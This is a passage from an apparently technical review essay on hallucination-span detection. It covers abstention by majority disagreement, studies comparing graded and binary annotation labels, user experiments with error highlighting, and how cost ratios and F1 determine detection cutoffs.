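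Rushdi and colleagues collected seven outputs for each misquoted span and measured the fraction that disagreed with the majority answer. If five of the seven agree, the disagreement is 2/7. The system gives the majority answer when disagreement is low and abstains when it is high. This decision uses only the order of the disagreement scores, so they don't have to be calibrated.

To choose the cutoff, they split the data 60 to 40 and calculated a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate. If a system makes $k$ errors on $n$ accepted spans, the bound $u$ is the error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would have probability $\alpha$:

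$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}u^i(1-u)^{n-i} = \alpha.$$

With two errors on 40 spans, the observed error rate is 5%, but the bound at $\alpha = 0.05$ is 15%. Trying several cutoffs and keeping the best one would make this bound too optimistic, so Rushdi and colleagues also applied a union bound, which divides $\alpha$ by the number of cutoffs. With seven cutoffs, the 15% bound rises to 20%.

On the development data, the system abstained on 44% of the misquotations and was right on 94% of the rest. It beat the best competition result when it abstained on only 14%. This comparison is rough, because the competition scores come from a different test set whose labels are not public.

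The 94% accuracy may also overstate how well the system corrects misquotations. In the competition, labeling every misquotation uncorrectable was right 67.52% of the time, and the best system reached only 68.18%. Seven outputs can easily agree that a misquotation is uncorrectable, so many accepted answers may be of this kind. The 94% doesn't show how often the system was right when it supplied a verse.

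The bound assumes that the spans are independent and resemble those the system will process later. The development set has only 50 annotated answers, and several misquotations in one answer may share a cause, such as a model's tendency to invent Hadiths on a particular subject. The system would also accept a false verse at any cutoff if seven outputs repeated it, because their disagreement would be 0.

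## Direct comparisons of graded and binary labels

To test whether graded labels are better than binary ones, a researcher has to change only the labels. The labels can differ in the training data, in the test data, or in the marked text shown to readers.

### Training on votes or on majorities

In the Learning with Disagreements competitions, teams predict how annotators will split over a text. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third competition, which had 15 teams and four datasets, none of them about hallucinations. In the largest, about five people judged each of 18,778 replies on Twitter and Reddit as ironic or not. In the other three, annotators rated replies for sarcasm from 1 to 6, rated how similar two questions were in meaning from −5 to 5, and judged whether one sentence follows from another.

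Every metric was graded rather than binary. For irony and inference, the organisers used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between predicted and actual vote shares across the labels. For the two rating scales, they used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predicted votes would have to move along the scale to match the actual votes. If a system predicts that everyone will answer 3 and everyone answers 5, the distance is 2.

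The Manhattan distance can penalise a correct forecast when there are few annotators, as can DistCE, the absolute gap between score and vote share. The team PromotionGo trained on absolute error to suit the Manhattan distance and tied for first place on irony.

| Distance from the annotators' votes (lower is better) | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
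| DeMeVa | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| Most frequent distribution, for every item | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |

These three teams led the overall ranking, and all of them predicted each annotator's answer separately and then combined the predictions. Opt-ICL and DeMeVa gave a large language model examples of the annotator's earlier answers. The Opt-ICL team found that these examples helped a lot, while demographic details such as age and gender hardly mattered. The method depends on having earlier data from each annotator, which was available here because everyone who labelled the test data had also labelled training data. A hallucination detector usually has to work for readers it has no data on.

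The competition shows that systems can learn to predict vote shares, but it doesn't show that vote shares are better training data than majority labels, because Leonardelli and colleagues do not report a system trained both ways. The graded metrics would also favour training on vote shares, because they reward only predicting the votes. And whether a reply is ironic depends only on people's judgment, whereas a date can be false even if every annotator accepts it.

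Among the hallucination detectors, SpanCalib-VLM comes closest to a direct test of graded against binary labels, but removing its vote-share loss may simply have left one of its outputs untrained.

A simple calculation shows how much information majority labels can lose. Suppose a fraction $q$ of annotators would mark each of many similar words, and three independent annotators label each word. A researcher could estimate $q$ from all the votes or from the share of words with a positive majority label, which has expected value $3q^2 - 2q^3$. The second column shows how many words the researcher needs with majority labels for each word needed with vote shares to estimate $q$ equally precisely.

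| Fraction of annotators who would mark the word | Words needed with majority labels, per word with vote shares |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.6 |
| 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 0.50 | 1.3 |

Vote shares therefore help most with words that few annotators would mark. Such words are common in the SHROOM-Visions data.

The calculation assumes that similar words have the same $q$. If they don't, majority labels can be better training data for some purposes. Suppose every name gets one of three votes, while a third of the dates get all three and the rest get none. A classifier that can't tell one date from another would learn a score of 0.33 for both names and dates from the vote shares. From majority labels, it would learn 0 for names and 0.33 for dates. If unanimous votes indicate real errors and single votes indicate quibbles over boundaries, majority labels give a more useful ranking. A fair experiment would therefore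 test detectors trained on each kind of label against facts checked in good sources, as well as against votes.

### Testing against one annotator or six

Machine translation offers a better test of whether graded labels change the evaluation of detectors. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for finding wrongly translated words on three collections of translations. The first contains Wikipedia texts in six languages, and the second contains texts on mixed subjects from the WMT24 translation competition. Each of these has a single set of labels. The third contains social media posts and biomedical abstracts in Italian and Dutch, and six professional translators corrected the translations in each language. A word counts as an error if a translator changed it or, in the WMT24 texts, if an annotator marked it.

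The unsupervised methods use only the translation model's internals. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability. A version that needs more computation runs the model ten times, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and measures how much the surprisal varies. The supervised method, XCOMET, is trained on human error labels. It normally gives binary labels, but it also calculates probabilities for minor, major and critical errors, so Sarti and colleagues added these probabilities to get a graded score.

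Each cell below gives average precision and then F1 at the best possible cutoff.

| Method | Wikipedia | WMT24 | Six translators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.34 / 0.50 | 0.05 / 0.09 | 0.17 / 0.27 |
| Surprisal | 0.43 / 0.53 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.23 / 0.32 |
| Variation in surprisal | 0.47 / 0.54 | not tested | 0.26 / 0.34 |
| XCOMET-XXL, binary marks | 0.43 / 0.41 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 0.22 / 0.31 |
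| XCOMET-XXL, graded scores | 0.56 / 0.55 | 0.16 / 0.24 | 0.33 / 0.37 |
| Average translator | – | – | 0.28 / 0.41 |

The two XCOMET rows compare binary and graded outputs from one model, with no change in its training. The graded scores do better throughout. Average precision exaggerates the advantage because it summarises performance at every cutoff, and binary marks offer only one. The F1 comparison is fairer, but it still favours the graded scores because Sarti and colleagues chose the cutoff for those scores using the test labels. By "calibrated", they mean that the cutoff is well chosen, and they did not measure whether a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of error.

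Whether XCOMET outperforms the average translator also depends on the metric. XCOMET's graded scores have higher average precision than the translator's binary corrections, but lower F1.

Sarti and colleagues counted how many translators had changed each word and calculated the rank correlation between these counts and each method's scores. They repeated this for every combination of one to six translators to see how the number of annotators affects the ranking of methods. With one translator, the confidence intervals of the better methods largely overlapped, so which method ranked first could depend on whose corrections they used. Adding translators made the ranking more reliable, and the correlations rose for every method shown.

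They interpret the rise as evidence that the methods reflect disagreement among translators. But averaging more labels raises correlations anyway, because it removes noise. Suppose a detector's ordinary (Pearson) correlation with one annotator is $c$ on average, the annotators' correlation with one another is $r$, and all of them mark equally often. The correlation with the mean of $L$ annotators is then

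$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{L}{1+(L-1)r}}.$$

If two annotators' marks correlate at $r = 0.3$, averaging the marks of six annotators raises a detector's correlation with the labels from 0.20 to 0.31, even if the detector is no better at predicting disagreement than at predicting a single person's marks.

With more translators, the variation in surprisal overtook XCOMET's binary marks. Ties in the labels may account for part of this, because they limit the rank correlation of a method that gives every word a different score. If one translator changes 17% of the words, the maximum correlation is 0.65. If six translators together change 40% of the words, and the counts are fairly evenly spread, the maximum is about 0.88. Binary marks do not get a comparable gain from finer labels. The comparison is therefore good evidence for using several annotators, but weaker evidence that variation in surprisal predicts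 their disagreement especially well.

A single set of labels can also count correct text as hallucinated. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for hallucinated spans, a prompted detector overlapped 7,542 of 10,066 human-marked spans. GPT-5.4 examined the other 2,524 and attributed 64% to human labelling errors. If that is right, about 16% of the marked spans are mistakes, and a perfect detector would lose points for not flagging them. The estimate may be too high, because one language model is judging spans that another missed, and the two may miss the same errors. With several annotators, many of these mistaken spans would get low vote shares.

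### Shaded text and plain marks

People tend to say they prefer graded highlights. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions*, Do, Dugan and colleagues (2024) showed 104 employees of a technology company an answer about Beyoncé's films, about half of it wrong. One version shaded all the text from red to green according to its score. Another highlighted only the parts with scores below 0.5, and a third printed the scores as numbers. Participants liked the full shading best, particularly when it covered phrases instead of single words. But they saw only one example, with scores made by hand, and the experiment did not test whether the shading helped them find more errors. The shaded version also marked correct text in green, so the preference for it may have had little to do with its graded colors.

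Experiments that measured performance show that even simple highlights can help. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), 120 people used a language model to compare the luggage space and length of cars. On a question the model usually got wrong, 26% of people without highlights chose the right car. This rose to 53% when numbers the model had given a probability of 50% or less were highlighted in red, and to 58% when the other numbers were also highlighted in green. Most of the improvement came from people who saw red highlights and asked the model again.

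The researchers arranged the difficult question so that wrong numbers tended to have low probabilities, which made the highlights more reliable than usual. The two colour schemes also contain the same information, since one cutoff produces both. The difference between 53% and 58% could easily be due to chance with groups of about 40. An experiment would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

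In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) more systematically varied the amount of information in the highlights. Twelve people used AI answers, some with planted errors, to help them answer questions about fictional company documents. Each participant used all four displays.

| Display | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
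| One colour for all suspect sentences | 84.4% |
| Separate colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
| Separate colours with explanations | 86.9% |

One colour clearly helped. The further gain from two colours could be chance (p = 0.17), and people took about 11% longer with two colours than with one. Participants still ranked the displays with more information as more useful. The colours showed the type of error, not its probability, so the result is only indirect evidence about graded scores. It does show that people's preference for a richer display isn't good evidence that they perform better with it.

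The highlights in this experiment were also unusually accurate, with 96.5% of sentences correctly labelled. In a later test, Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels in half of the items. Accuracy was 78.6% on those items and 90.0% on the others, though the two sets of items contained different questions.

Two experiments used several people's judgments to decide what to highlight. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, six programmers corrected each piece of machine-written code, and the researchers recorded the fraction who changed each token. Thirty other programmers then worked on the same code with highlights on tokens that at least four of the six had changed, highlights on tokens with low generation probabilities, or no highlights.

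| | No highlights | Low generation probability | Changed by at least four of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |

Programmers worked faster with highlights based on votes than with highlights based on generation probabilities. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance, and so could the time that vote-based highlights saved compared with no highlights. A ten-minute limit may have hidden part of the effect, because 70% of participants reached it with probability-based highlights and 70% reached it with no highlights. The difference in speed is evidence that the source of a score matters, but the programmers saw the votes only as binary highlights. When they later saw other designs, they strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities.

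*QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the six translators' corrections, had three translators correct each text and used their edits to make graded highlights. It marked a word as a minor error if two of them had changed it and as a major error if all three had. In the main experiment, 24 other professional translators worked on the same texts. Each saw these highlights, two-level highlights from XCOMET, two-level highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty, or no highlights.

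No kind of highlight made the translators consistently faster. With highlights, they corrected 16 to 20% more of the serious errors that the researchers had planted, but most said that the highlights hadn't helped them find errors. Translators into Italian edited more than twice as much text with highlights as without, while translators into Dutch edited about a third less. The experiment had three people per condition in each language, so it could have missed moderate effects. It had no version with the same highlights in a single colour, so it can't show whether using two levels helped.

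The medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues used finer shading, but accuracy did not improve. Shading raised agreement with correct AI answers from 0.827 to 0.886, but it raised agreement with wrong ones almost as much, from 0.517 to 0.573. Since half of the answers were wrong, the two effects cancelled out. This experiment also had no plain highlights for comparison.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compared percentages with simple labels, but for whole answers. Each of 5,151 people saw one chatbot answer. Some saw a label for high or low confidence, and others saw "85%" or "30%". People trusted the chatbot slightly less with percentages than with labels, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. Once they learned whether the answer was correct, the kind of indicator no longer had a detectable effect. A finer scale should be most useful for deciding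 which of several answers to check first, but the study could not test this because each person saw only one answer.

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight other people, who interpreted a percentage in several ways. Some thought it was the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. Readers who misunderstand what a score measures can be misled even if it is perfectly calibrated.

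None of these experiments tested whether people catch more errors with graded shading than with plain marks made from the same scores, so their results don't show whether graded shading helps.

### Two readers, two cutoffs

The theoretical argument for graded scores is stronger, because readers need different cutoffs. The cutoff for rewriting a word, $c/(c+m)$, also applies to a reader deciding whether to check a word, where $c$ is how bad a false alarm is and $m$ is how bad a missed error is. Someone skimming a film summary might consider the two equally bad, which gives a cutoff of 0.5. For a pharmacist reading dosage instructions, a missed error might be nine times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a cutoff of 0.1.

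Suppose a calibrated detector scores 1,000 words. It assigns a hallucination probability of 0.02 to 900 of them, 0.2 to 60 and 0.8 to 40. On average, these groups contain 18, 12 and 32 hallucinated words, respectively. In the table, each false alarm carries a penalty of 1.

| Cutoff | False alarms | Missed errors | Cost if a miss costs 1 | Cost if a miss costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 30 | 38 | 278 |
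| 0.1 | 56 | 18 | 74 | 218 |

Each cutoff is best for one reader and clearly worse for the other. A detector that outputs only one set of binary marks can use only one of these cutoffs, but if it outputs scores, each reader can apply their own.

A sceptic could object that most detectors have one known use, and that binary labels are enough for it. If only pharmacists will read the text, a developer can set the cutoff at 0.1 and show binary marks, and the pharmacists will check the same words they would have checked if they had seen the scores. The scores wouldn't even have to be calibrated, because the developer could try several cutoffs on labelled text and keep the one whose errors do the least harm. Two known uses would require only two sets of marks.

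This objection is correct as long as the use and the text stay the same. But suppose the developer switches to a better language model that cuts the odds of an error to a third for every kind of word. A score of 0.2 should then become 0.08, so the 60 words in the middle group are no longer worth the pharmacist checking. The 40 words at 0.8 should drop to 0.57 and still need checking. With calibrated scores, the developer can make this correction from the change in odds alone. Binary marks made at a cutoff of 0.1 put all 100 words in one group, and no later correction can separate them. A reader with time to check only 40 words also can't use these marks to pick the 40 most likely to be wrong.

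The argument supports graded scores, but it doesn't require graded training labels, because a classifier trained on binary labels can also produce calibrated scores.

### The cutoff that maximises F1

Many papers avoid choosing costs and pick the cutoff with the best F1. That choice implies a cost ratio too. Suppose a calibrated detector marks $n$ words, of which $A$ are hallucinated on average, and the text contains $H$ hallucinated words on average. For a long text, F1 is approximately

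$$F = \frac{2A}{n+H}.$$

Marking one more word, with probability $p$ of being hallucinated, changes this to

$$\frac{2A+2p}{n+H+1},$$

which is larger than $F$ exactly when $2p > F$. So the detector should keep adding words, starting with the highest scores, as long as $p$ is more than half the current F1. If the best attainable value is $F^*$, the best cutoff is $F^*/2$. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this cutoff is never above 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only for a perfect detector.

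In the example with 1,000 words, marking the 40 words at 0.8 gives an F1 of 64/102, or 0.63. The cutoff is half of that, 0.31, so the words at 0.2 should stay unmarked. Marking them too would lower F1 to 88/162, or 0.54. The cutoff derived for intersection over union (IoU) in SHROOM-Visions, $J/(1+J)$, is the same rule, because an IoU of $J$ on a pooled set of words corresponds to an F1 of $2J/(1+J)$.

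The rule helps to explain XCOMET's poor results with binary marks. Its best F1 with graded scores was 0.55 on the Wikipedia translations and 0.24 on the WMT24 texts. If the scores were calibrated, the best cutoffs would be about 0.28 and 0.12. By default, XCOMET seems to mark a word only when the chance of an error is much higher than that. On the Italian Wikipedia translations, the two sizes of XCOMET were correct on 51 to 60% of the words they marked, but they found only 26 to 32% of the errors. If the default is to choose the single most likely label, it could leave a word unmarked when an error is more likely than not. For example, a word with a 0.4 chance of being correct and a 0.2 chance of each of the three kinds of error would count as correct.

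On the Wikipedia texts, the binary marks had a lower F1 than marking every word. About 34% of the words were errors, so marking every word gives an F1 of about 0.51, compared with 0.41 for the larger XCOMET model's default marks. The graded scores had an F1 of 0.55, only slightly better than marking every word.

Setting $F^*/2$ equal to $c/(c+m)$ gives the cost ratio that F1 implies:

$$\frac{m}{c} = \frac{2}{F^*} - 1.$$

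At an F1 of 0.55, a missed error counts as much as 2.6 false alarms, and at 0.24 it counts as much as 7.3. F1 therefore gives a missed error more weight when the detector performs worse on the test texts, even though the harm to a reader is the same.
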